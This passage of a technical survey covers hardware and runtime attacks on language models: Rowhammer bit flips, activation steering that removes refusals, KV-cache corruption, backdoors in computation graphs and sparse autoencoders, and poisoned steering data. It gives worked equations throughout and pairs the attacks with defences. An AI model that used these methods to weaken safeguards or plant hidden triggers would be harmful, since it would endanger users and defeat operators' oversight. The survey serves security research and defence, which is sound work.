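| GDDRHammer | 758 | GPU and host memory, with the IOMMU off |

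Their figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to about 95 flips per bank, lower than the 129 in that paper's abstract. By either count, GPUBreach achieved more than GDDRHammer with far fewer flips. The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of the danger once an attacker can reach the page tables.

An attacker with that much access no longer depends on weak cells and can write any value to any weight. GPUBreach instead altered one branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in GPU memory, and the accuracy of image models fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Every weight was still correct, so a check of the weights would miss the attack. In the grid, this is a runtime change to activations.

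### Language models, mostly in simulation

Most studies of bit flips in language models simulate the attack in software. Researchers work out which bits an attacker would want to flip, change them, and measure the result. This shows how fragile a model is, but not whether anyone could flip those bits in a real machine.

At 758 flips per gigabyte, about one memory cell in 11 million is weak enough to flip. An attack that needs one particular bit has to get that bit stored in a suitable weak cell, and an attack that needs 50 has to do this 50 times. Corrupting the page tables avoids this problem, but an attacker who has done that can overwrite whole layers and does not need to keep the number of flips small.

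SBFA tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one chosen bit flip pushed each of them below chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 68 per cent to zero. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which an operator would soon notice. The flips did not need to create extreme weights, so checking only for those is not a sufficient defence.

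The search found 52 bits in the Llama model that could each do this alone. There may be more, because the search tested only a short list of promising candidates. But the model has about 128 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of the 52 about once in 2.5 billion tries. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report in *Invisible Hands* that random flips don't disrupt language models. A top exponent bit is a much easier target than these 52, but flipping one will not necessarily ruin a large model.

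Using 8-bit integers helped only partly. When only the integer weights could be flipped, a single flip was enough in 11 of SBFA's 14 tests, and the other three took between three and seven. On MMLU, the search found at most two critical bits per model among the integer weights, compared with 8 to 53 in BF16. An 8-bit model is therefore much less likely to be harmed by an accidental flip, but it is less well protected against someone who has studied it. It also keeps some floating-point numbers, including biases, and when the search could flip those too, one flip was enough in all 14 tests.

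Other simulations aimed for subtler effects. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used fewer than 50 bit flips to make models give chosen wrong answers to selected questions, such as who was the first US president, with little effect on answers to unrelated questions. The result resembles PoisonGPT's false fact about the moon landing, but here the false fact would exist only in memory.

In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. They found that some experts are active mainly when an answer is about to end. Disrupting the route to those experts made answers up to 87 times longer, and the customer pays for every extra token. The experiments behind that figure included switching experts off directly as well as flipping bits. The experiments ran on A100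 GPUs, on which the GPUHammer researchers had found no bit flips.

TFL and SBFA assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for open models. Almalky and colleagues dropped this assumption. They found vulnerable positions in a public model, and attacking the same positions still worked after someone had fine-tuned that model on private data. A company that fine-tunes an open model therefore gains little protection from keeping its own version secret. The result is less worrying for a developer that hasn't published its architecture.

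PrisonBreak, which removes a model's refusals with at most 25 bit flips, may be an exception to the lack of evidence from physical hardware. GPUBreach lists it among the attacks that researchers have carried out with Rowhammer on GPUs.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim that deserves much less confidence. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, they report flipping a chosen bit of a small DeepSeek model in main memory in about 32 seconds, which cut its accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero. They give a rate of 464 memory accesses a second. Main memory refreshes each row at least every 64 milliseconds, so that rate allows about 30 accesses between refreshes, but known Rowhammer thresholds are in the thousands. Unless they counted something other than single accesses, Rowhammer can't explain their result.

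### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. Researchers believe that NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation GPUs store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct any single bit flip in those 16 bytes and to detect any two. If there are three or more, the hardware may try to correct the data but change it to another wrong value, without raising an alert.

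ECC would have stopped the original GPUHammer attack, but it takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, so it is usually off by default on these cards. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

GPUThor has since shown that Rowhammer can defeat ECC on GDDR6 GPUs. ECC is still worth turning on because it blocks the simpler attacks. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can be evidence of an attack, which an operator should investigate. But ECC doesn't protect against someone who can write to memory normally, because the hardware computes new check bits for whatever they write.

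### Hashing weights again while the model runs

An operator can also compute a checksum of the weights just after loading them and recompute it at intervals. Any bit flip still present during a check changes the result. The reference checksum has to come from the weights in memory rather than the stored file, because loading may convert the weights or split them across several GPUs.

An A6000 can read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (35 GB) from its memory in about a twentieth of a second. Computing a secure checksum takes longer, so an operator may prefer to check one part of the model at a time. If a full pass then takes an hour, an altered weight could affect answers for up to an hour before the check detects it.

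A checksum mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because memory also fails by accident, but reloading the model repairs the weights in either case. An attack can also go undetected, because the checksum doesn't cover the KV cache or the program, and an attacker who controls the GPU's memory, as in GPUBreach, might alter the checking code or restore the weights before each check. The reference value and the comparison should therefore be on another machine. Customers can't read the server's memory, so they would have to rely on checks of the model's outputs.

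### Keeping tenants apart

The GPUHammer attack fails if the attacker's data and the victim's are never in the same memory bank. Giving each customer a whole GPU ensures this, as does NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU's memory into physically separate parts. If customers take turns on a GPU without dividing its memory, their data can still be in the same bank.

GPUHammer treats Multi-Instance GPU and NVIDIA's confidential computing, which assigns whole GPUs to one protected virtual machine, as barriers to its attack. GPUBreach lists its own attack's success against both as unknown. Unlike GPUHammer's attack, GPUBreach's corrupts the attacking program's own page tables, so it doesn't need a neighbour's data to begin with. It also works on a machine with only one customer, so keeping other customers away won't help if that customer runs an untrusted program on the GPU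 that serves the model.

### Which accelerators are vulnerable

Researchers have demonstrated bit flips on several GPUs with GDDR6 memory, but not on the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models. Those use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks its chips in layers. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the researchers also tried and failed to compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

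| GPU | Memory | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips demonstrated |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips demonstrated |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), L4 | GDDR6 | No flips observed |
| Various newer cards | GDDR6X, GDDR7 | Tested, not compromised |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips observed |
| H100, B200 | HBM3 or HBM3e | No attack demonstrated |

The vulnerable cards still matter for language models. An A6000 can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, and smaller companies run models on such hardware.

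The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. An attack has to suit the memory chip and its built-in protections, so a failed attempt may only mean that the researchers hadn't found the right approach. The A100's memory also corrects single errors internally, which could hide bit flips. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped in HBM2, an older version of the A100's memory, after about 20,000 row activations, so stacked memory isn't immune in principle. NVIDIA's security notice lists four GPU generations as possibly affected, including Hopper, which includes the H100, and Blackwell, which includes the B200.

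## Steering activations while the model runs

An attacker whose code runs inside the serving program can rewrite the model's activations at each step without changing the released weights or exploiting weak memory cells. This technique is called activation steering, and most people who use it have legitimate reasons, such as studying how a model works.

### How steering works

Many concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to a direction in a model's activations. Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea back to image generators, where researchers could change a facial expression by shifting the internal numbers in a fixed direction. In 2017, researchers found a single neuron in a language model that tracked sentiment. They could push the generated text towards the sentiment they wanted by fixing the neuron's activation.

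The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, record the activations at one layer and subtract the averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(A) - \text{mean}(B)$$

The result, v, is a steering vector. While the model generates text, the program adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number a is the strength, and a negative a pushes the model the other way.

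Suppose the activations have only two entries, the first reflecting tone and the second the subject. Two cheerful prompts produce (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two gloomy ones produce (−2, 3) and (0, 1). The averages are (3, 2) and (−1, 2), so their difference, v, is (4, 0). The second entry is 0 because the differences in subject averaged out.

Now take a new prompt with h = (−1, 1). Before the next layer, the model divides the vector by its root mean square. Say the answer is cheerful if the first entry is then positive, and stays on the subject if the second is at least 0.5:

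| Strength a | h' | After normalisation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Gloomy, on the subject |
| 0.1 | (−0.6, 1) | (−0.73, 1.21) | Still gloomy |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Cheerful, on the subject |
| 3 | (11, 1) | (1.41, 0.13) | Cheerful, but off the subject |

At a strength of 3, the added vector is so large that normalisation shrinks the information about the subject to almost nothing. Steering real models too strongly causes a similar failure, in which their text becomes repetitive or meaningless.

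A steering vector can also contain more than its maker intended. If the cheerful prompts had been longer than the gloomy ones, v would also push activations towards whatever long prompts have in common.

Steering needs no training, and the model returns to normal as soon as the program stops adding the vector v. An intruder can therefore stop steering before anyone investigates.

### Trojan Activation Attack and the refusal direction

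Steering becomes an attack when someone chooses a harmful v. Wang and Shu (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Trojan Activation Attack*, using the TA² method mentioned above. Their steering vector was the average difference between the activations of a chat model and those of a "teacher" model that had no safety training. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the teacher could be the original Llama-2-7B.

They also recorded the chat model's activations for pairs of answers to the same inappropriate request, one refusing and one complying. At layer 7 the activations for refusals and compliant answers were mixed together, but by layer 10 they formed separate clusters. This fits their finding that steering worked best in the middle layers, since steering can push activations from one cluster to the other only where the clusters exist.

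Wang and Shu tested two chat models on truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness. They say the attack was highly effective and added little or no computation. In their scenario, the attacker offers the steered model through a web service or uploads it to a model-sharing site. An upload has to contain the vector and the code that adds it, so the change would be persistent. The runtime version needs an intruder on a server that somebody else operates.

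The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues (2024) gave attackers a more specific target. The earlier section on checkpoints described how people remove this direction, r, from a model's weights. A program can instead remove it from the activations as the model runs:

$$h' = h - r\,(r\cdot h)$$

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas this operation changes an activation only to the extent that the activation points along r, so it should disturb ordinary requests less. An intruder could also add r, which would push the model towards refusing harmless requests and make it less useful to everyone.

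In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) altered activations without changing the prompt. Taking the best of up to 32 attempts per request, they obtained actionable answers from Llama-4-Scout to 30 per cent of 520 harmful requests. A single refusal direction may be too simple an account, because later work they cite treats detecting harm and refusing as two separate directions.

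### Harmless directions that weaken refusals

These attacks all use directions chosen for their effect on safety. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering weakens refusals even when nobody intends it to. They steered each of three models with 1,000 random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering.

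On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer in 4.6 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8 per cent. The rate varied widely with the type of request, and for Llama it ranged from 0.1 per cent for sexual content to 13 per cent for fraud and deception. A second language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. When people checked answers it had labelled harmful, 94 per cent were harmful. At the steering strength used, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1 per cent.

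Random directions serve as a baseline. In practice, developers often take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 of them on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6 per cent, so directions with clear and harmless meanings were no safer than random ones. In a smaller test with a single request, the features produced harmful answers more often than random directions did, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

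Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request and 353 to at least five. If every feature had been equally dangerous, about 99 per cent would have produced at least one harmful answer, so some features are riskier than others. But the riskiest represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity" or "providing a list of options", and a feature that worked on one request usually failed on others. An operator therefore can't make a short list of dangerous features and block them.

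Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering disturbs the processing from which a refusal develops, because it had much less effect in the late layers, where that processing is largely complete. They also found almost no overlap between the harmful features and a known refusal direction, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that these features point away from refusal. Their explanation is plausible, though they did not identify the processing itself.

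They also combined random directions into a single vector that raised the rate of harmful answers to other requests. They needed access to a steering interface and the model's answers, but not to the weights. Some companies let customers steer models as a paid feature, so a customer could do this without breaking into anything.

Two other studies found larger effects with vectors made for ordinary purposes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models. Steering one of them, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, towards "Self-Awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80 per cent. *Steering Externalities* (2026) used vectors that make a model more compliant or better at producing a standard data format. On Llama and Gemma models, these raised the success rate of adaptive jailbreak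 prompts to as much as 99 per cent, partly by making the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. These results are striking cases rather than averages, so they don't contradict the 4.6 per cent.

The damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that it comes from a distinct component of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect, and that developers can remove this component. That would help people who steer models honestly, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who would want to leave the component in. An attacker might also poison the steering data and vectors that people share, as Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) did in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*.

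### How a small change spreads

Later layers can amplify whatever someone adds to an earlier one. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small disturbances to a single token's activations through every layer of a model. The disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled its size in the middle layers, except when it was so small that rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic hid it.

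A disturbance to a model's activations can grow without changing the answer. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that activations fall into regions where small changes hardly affect the output, but that equally small changes at the boundary between two regions can alter it a great deal. These boundaries became sharper with training and model size. Prompts with different meanings fell in different regions.

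The leakage from rank-one edits followed the same pattern, appearing first where the model's output was already uncertain. A small change in activations may be enough to change the response to a request near the boundary between refusal and compliance. This could also explain why the vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested worked on only some requests, although the team did not measure how close each request was to a boundary.

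Generating text amplifies small changes further, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If steering changes the first word of an answer from "Sorry" to "Sure", every later step starts from different text, even after the intruder stops steering. The size of a steering vector is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### Why not replace the whole model?

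*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that attacks that steer a model's activations generally require direct access to the inference process or the hidden states. An intruder with that access could often replace the model with a backdoored one, which would persist after restarts and require no further intervention.

Wang and Shu justified their attack by assuming that the attacker can't afford to fine-tune a model. That was a fair assumption in 2023, but editing weights directly is now so cheap that cost alone no longer gives an attacker much reason to prefer steering. An attacker can even build a steering vector into the weights, as SteerEdit does.

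A better reason to alter activations is that an attacker may not have the access needed to change the weights. Jenny and colleagues point out that many servers already run code that intercepts activations, for instance to log them, measure speed or customise how the model picks its next word. Such a plugin might have no permission to change the stored weights, but code that can read an activation inside the process can usually overwrite it too. Someone who compromised the plugin's supplier would gain control of the activations without touching a model file. If the server loads the plugin at every start, the change persists across restarts, even though all the weights match the release.

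An intruder may also want to leave no altered file behind. Steering from inside a running process does not change the checksums of the weights on disk or in memory, so both checks described so far would pass. After a restart, the only evidence would be in an earlier copy of the server's memory, in access logs, or in answers that the unaltered model would not give.

Steering can also be limited to certain requests. A program can add v only for one customer, or only for ten minutes. To do this with a replacement model, the intruder would have to keep two models in memory and route requests between them. A steering vector is much easier to bring in unnoticed because it is so much smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KiB at 16 bits each, while the model takes up 16 GB.

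An intruder who controls the whole server and wants a lasting change would do better to alter the weights than to steer activations. An operator who finds unauthorised steering should therefore also check the model files, because the intruder may have altered the weights too.

### Faults in the KV cache

Attackers can also change activations through the KV cache, without running code inside the serving program. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens. By default it keeps a single copy of the blocks for any shared opening text, such as an operator's standing instructions.

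Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated memory faults in these shared blocks by using software to flip single bits in the cached values of Qwen3-8B. Their 2,400 trials covered all 16 bits of a BF16 number. The top exponent bit caused about 72 per cent of the cases in which the model collapsed into gibberish. Flips at 13 of the 16 positions almost never caused a collapse, so any changes were in fluent text. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen", an error nobody would notice without the original answer for comparison.

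The damage affected only requests that shared the altered text, and it didn't fade. Yamamoto and Matsuura tracked 24,000 later requests on two models, and the total damage grew in proportion to the number of requests. The damage ends when the server discards the cached block or someone clears the cache, but a server may keep a popular block indefinitely.

These results show that an attacker can corrupt a model's output, but not that they can control it. An attacker who flips a random bit can't choose to make the answer say "Oxygen", and in most trials some of the requests processed together were unaffected. The researchers also assumed that an attacker can flip any bit they choose, and they say that nobody has yet physically reached a particular shared block with Rowhammer.

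In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) instead attacked the block table, which records the blocks that belong to each request. For example, if the last bit flips in an entry containing 6 (110 in binary), the entry becomes 7. Block 7 may belong to another customer, in which case the model reads keys and values from that customer's conversation. The weights, the prompt and the cached values are still correct, but attention uses the wrong block, so in the grid this is a runtime change to activations.

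This gives an attacker more influence over the answer, because they can write the conversation that the victim's request will read. Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 248 medical scenarios based on patients' messages, with five language models as judges. Depending on the models, 5.2 to 41.1 per cent of the altered answers recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The same fault in the attacker's own row of the table can reveal another customer's text.

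Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, CacheTrap, which looks for bits in the cached values that trigger a behaviour chosen by the attacker. The evidence for the three attacks differs considerably:

| Attack | What the fault alters | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | A cached value in a shared block | Software simulation only |
| CacheTrap | A selected cached value | Search for critical bits, with GPUHammer's bit flips reproduced separately |
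| BlockJack on vLLM | An entry in the block table | Physical Rowhammer, as a proof of concept |
| BlockJack on SGLang and Sonar, two other serving programs | An entry in the equivalent table | Software emulation |

vLLM's developers confirmed the BlockJack vulnerability in September 2026, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it in November. Both proposed patches that validate the assignment of blocks to requests. Wang and colleagues found the patches effective, at some cost in speed.

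To detect faults in the cached values, Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum for each shared block, which the server verifies before it processes each batch of requests. The checksum detects any single flipped bit, limits the damage to one batch and slows the server very little. It probably wouldn't detect BlockJack, because the block that the victim's request reads is intact.

### Can a model detect that someone is steering it?

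Steering leaves the weights and files intact, so it would be useful if the model itself could detect it. In 2025 tests, production Claude models could not reliably report an injected vector. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to train seven open models to do so. They fine-tuned an adapter for each model on examples with an injected vector for one of 500 concepts, such as "London", and on others with random noise or no injection.

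They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Before training, the models reported an injection in at most 8.1 per cent of steered cases. After training, the rate ranged from 43.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 95.5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the right concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. None of the seven models reported an injection on clean inputs.

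Gemma 2 9B, one of the models, did worse in other tests. When the researchers varied which token received the vector, the model raised false alarms in 4 to 6 per cent of cases. When they trained it to detect injections in an early layer, it claimed to be steered every time. At a rate of 5 per cent, a service with 100,000 clean requests a day would have 5,000 false alarms. The detectors also worked only on fairly strong vectors that resembled those in training, so they would miss the random directions that weakened refusals in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

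Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions and steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer for each. After the detection training, all five gave that wrong answer more often. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Wrong answer given, before training | Wrong answer given, after training |
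|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Part of this increase is less alarming than it looks, because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, and their fluent answers were disproportionately the intended wrong ones.

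The result was similar for harmful requests. With a vector that pushed Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance, the fine-tuned version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. But without steering, it already complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 1 per cent for the original. Well over half of the gap therefore probably comes from damage that fine-tuning did to the model's safety training, rather than from greater sensitivity to steering.

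The researchers also found that in Gemma 2 9B, injected vectors gradually turn towards one shared direction as they pass through the later layers, and the trained model reports an injection when the activations point that way. Detection does not remove the injected vector, so it continues to influence the answer. To prevent harm, a separate part of the serving system would have to act on the report, for example by withholding the answer.

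Detection training can also make a model much worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on a test of school maths problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0. Applying the adapter at nine tenths of its strength kept detection intact but raised the two scores only to 58.0 and 33.2. The Qwen models' scores fell less. An operator could avoid most of this loss by loading the adapter only for occasional checks, but each check would cover only the requests made while it was loaded.

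## Stored files that change activations

Steering a model at runtime requires access to the running program. An attacker without that access may still be able to alter something the program loads alongside the weights, such as the computation graph, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. The change survives restarts, and the model's weights still match the release.

### Extra operations in the computation graph

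Developers often export a finished model to a format such as ONNX, which describes the computation graph explicitly so that the model can run on many kinds of hardware. Anyone who can edit an ONNX file can add operations to the graph, and the format has no built-in check that would reveal them.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used such operations to plant a backdoor in two small chat models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. In simplified form, the operations compute:

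$$h' = h + t\,c(h)$$

Here t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and c(h) is a correction that weakens refusals. The researchers derived the correction much as one would derive any steering vector, from the difference between the model's average activations on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

If t is 0, h′ is exactly h. Unlike a rank-one edit to the weights, a test in the graph need not affect inputs similar to the trigger. If it doesn't, the model gives the same answers as before on any input without the trigger, and a benchmark made up of such inputs will show no difference, however many questions it has.

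The published attack may not be this precise. Read literally, its pseudocode switches the backdoor on if any single token of the trigger phrase appears in the prompt, so an ordinary prompt that shares a word with the phrase might activate it. Schulz and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

The graph also has to record that the trigger appeared. Later steps take the earlier tokens from the KV cache, so the added operations store a marker there and check for it at each step.

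The unaltered models complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. With the backdoor active, Phi-3 mini complied with 62 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B with 70 per cent. Answers took about 1.2 per cent longer, or 5 milliseconds added to 400. The evidence on ordinary use is limited because the researchers compared ordinary answers by eye and ran no benchmarks. They also don't explain how they decided whether an answer to a harmful request counted as a success.

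As with any altered graph, comparing the learned weights with the release does not reveal the change. The vector used in the correction is a new constant that isn't in the release, so checking the released weights one by one will miss it.

Traditional model checksums are also ineffective, but only if they leave out the graph. Schulz and colleagues call them ineffective without that qualification, though they recommend hashing the graph as well. A single ONNX file can't exceed 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in separate files, and an operator may verify those files and forget the much smaller one that contains the graph.

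HiddenLayer, the security company behind ShadowLogic, claimed in 2024 that backdoors of this kind persist through fine-tuning. This is plausible because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its operations. The evidence comes from *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), which used an image model that detects people. HiddenLayer had not tested the claim on a language model when the ShadowLogic paper appeared. Fine-tuning might shift the model's activations enough that the stored correction no longer fits them. If a company fine-tunes the original weights and exports a new graph, that graph would not contain the extra operations.

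DeepPayload, an earlier attack from 2021, modified image models in phone apps in a similar way. It added a small network that detects the trigger and operations that change the model's output when the network finds it. In tests on five models with samples from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5 per cent of the time. The attack added less than 2 milliseconds per image and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 per cent. The researchers also found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, some popular or important for security, though this doesn't mean anyone had attacked them.

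### Poisoned steering data

A steering vector is computed from two sets of prompts, so someone who shares the prompts can influence the vector without editing it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues considered an attacker who publishes the prompts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector comes from the prompts. The attack is in the wording of the prompts, so a careful user who recomputes the vector will get the same numbers and confirm only that the calculation was correct.

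The attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms, such as "letter" with "message". Each replacement slightly shifts the activations, and the attacker keeps those that turn the vector towards a direction r that weakens refusals. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(v,r)=\frac{v\cdot r}{|v|\,|r|}$$

It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first entry of an activation reflects a writing style, such as bullet points, and the second reflects willingness to answer harmful requests, so that r is (0, 1):

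| Wording | Average with the style | Average without it | v | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (14, 3) | (2, 3) | (12, 0) | 0 |
| Altered | (14, 5.5) | (2, 0.5) | (12, 5) | 0.38 |

The length of (12, 5) is 13, since 144 + 25 = 169, and v·r is 5, so the cosine between v and r is 5/13. The vector has turned by about 23 degrees. Its first entry is still 12, so it changes the writing style as much as before, and a user who tries it on harmless prompts will see the effect the label describes.

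The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four harmless effects: Spanish, French, lower case and bold text. Each vector came from 20 pairs of prompts, and the attack replaced about 120 of their tokens, or 4 to 6 per cent. The original vectors' cosines with r were at most 0.10 in absolute value. After the attack, the average cosine for each of the eight combinations of model and effect was between 0.22 and 0.59. These values are large for such models, because two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

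With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20 and 55 per cent of harmful requests. Ordinary steering can also weaken refusals, so the fair comparison is with the unpoisoned vectors at the same strength. With those, the models gave harmful answers less than 11 per cent of the time in seven of the eight combinations and 25 per cent of the time in the other. The poisoning added 19 to 51 percentage points.

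A larger cosine generally meant more harm, but not always. For Llama, the cosine rose slightly less with the lower-case vector than with the bold one (0.47 against 0.49), but the lower-case vector did more harm, adding 51 points against 44. The intended effects hardly weakened, and in two cases they became noticeably stronger. The lower-case vector for Gemma worked on only 14 per cent of harmless prompts even before the attack, so a user would probably have rejected it anyway.

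Reading the prompts is a poor defence. A language model that the researchers asked to look for tampering flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Removing the part of the vector that lies along r works much better:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot r)\,r$$

In the example, this gives (12, 5) − 5 × (0, 1) = (12, 0), the original vector. In the experiments, the subtraction removed about 82 per cent of the increase in harmful answers on average and changed the intended effect by at most 9 points. The researchers tested an attacker who kept the cosine low enough to pass a check in only one combination, and that attacker lost nearly all of the benefit.

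This defence depends on knowing which direction to remove. Defending against a vector poisoned to make a model write insecure code would require a different r, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested only refusals. Users should therefore also test a downloaded vector on requests the model ought to refuse, as they recommend.

### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder E turns an activation h into a list of features z, most of them zero, and a decoder D turns the features back into an approximate activation:

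$$z = E(h),\qquad \hat h = D(z)$$

Researchers who only want to read the features can ignore ĥ. To change the model's behaviour, they can edit z and replace h with ĥ in the model. The decoder then determines what the later layers receive.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* exploits this by retraining only the decoder. Suppose an activation produces two features, "code" with a value of 3 and "English" with a value of 1. The original decoder represents them as the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns (3, 1). If an attacker changes the direction for "code" to (1, 0.5), the decoder returns (3, 2.5). The feature values are still 3 and 1, so someone who looks only at the features will find nothing wrong.

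The researchers trained decoders to make three language models insert a harmless line, which prints "Hello World", into code they wrote. They repeated this at every layer for which they had a sparse autoencoder, and tested each on 139 programming tasks. In a second version, the model was supposed to insert the line if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and leave it out if the year was 2023. All figures are percentages of tasks:

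| Model | Line inserted, no trigger needed (median layer) | Correct for both years (median layer) | Correct for both years (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4 | 9.0 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8 | 10.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 14.0 | 68.3 |

The constant version worked at every layer, but the triggered one was unreliable. With Llama, the median decoder inserted the line in 49.6 per cent of tasks even when the year was 2023. However, an attacker needs only one good layer to publish, and at one of Gemma's early layers the backdoor had no false triggers. Each result comes from a single training run, and the best layers were selected from about 30 attempts, so their results may be somewhat better than a repeat would produce.

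The usual quality measures for sparse autoencoders showed little sign of the attack. At the nine layers the researchers checked, the error in ĥ rose by at most 4.2 per cent. At one Qwen layer, however, a measure of how well the model still predicts text fell from 76.8 to 60.5 per cent.

The combined system can score higher on benchmarks with the altered file than with the original. Llama solved 67.6 per cent of the programming tasks on its own. With the original autoencoder in place, it solved a median of 20.1 per cent, because the autoencoder was a poor fit. With the backdoored one, it solved 33.8 per cent.

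### HAMLOCK and altered hardware

An attacker who designs or makes the chip can put part of the backdoor in it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) covers custom chips for small devices, which companies often hire outside manufacturers to make. It does not cover ordinary GPUs.

The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons in an image classifier so that they respond unusually strongly to the trigger, a small square in the image. With this change alone, the model still classifies the image correctly. But if those neurons' activations are high enough, a circuit in the chip raises the score of the category the attacker wants.

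The circuit can be tiny because it can detect large floating-point values by comparing eight exponent bits, without doing any arithmetic. This works because every number from 32 up to 64 has a larger exponent than any positive number below 32. Chip-design software estimated the extra area at no more than 0.1 per cent and the extra power at no more than 3.4 per cent, though a manufactured chip might differ.

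On four image datasets, HAMLOCK succeeded every time with one altered neuron and 93 to 100 per cent of the time with three. Without the circuit, the same models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6 per cent of triggered images, so checking their answers would rarely reveal the attack. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3 percentage points. The attack has been shown only for classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. Controlling a long text with a simple circuit would be much harder.

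### Recording where the change is and where it acts

All these attacks persist, and all of them affect activations or the scores computed from them. But the altered object differs, and it is the object that someone has to find and replace. An incident record therefore needs separate entries for where the change is stored and where it takes effect:

| Attack | Stored in | Takes effect on | Active |
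|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLogic | The computation graph | Activations in many layers | When the trigger appears |
| Poisoned steering data | Shared prompts and the vector made from them | Activations at the steered layer | On every steered request |
| Backdoored sparse autoencoder | The decoder's weights | Activations at one layer | Whenever the program puts ĥ back, or only with a trigger |
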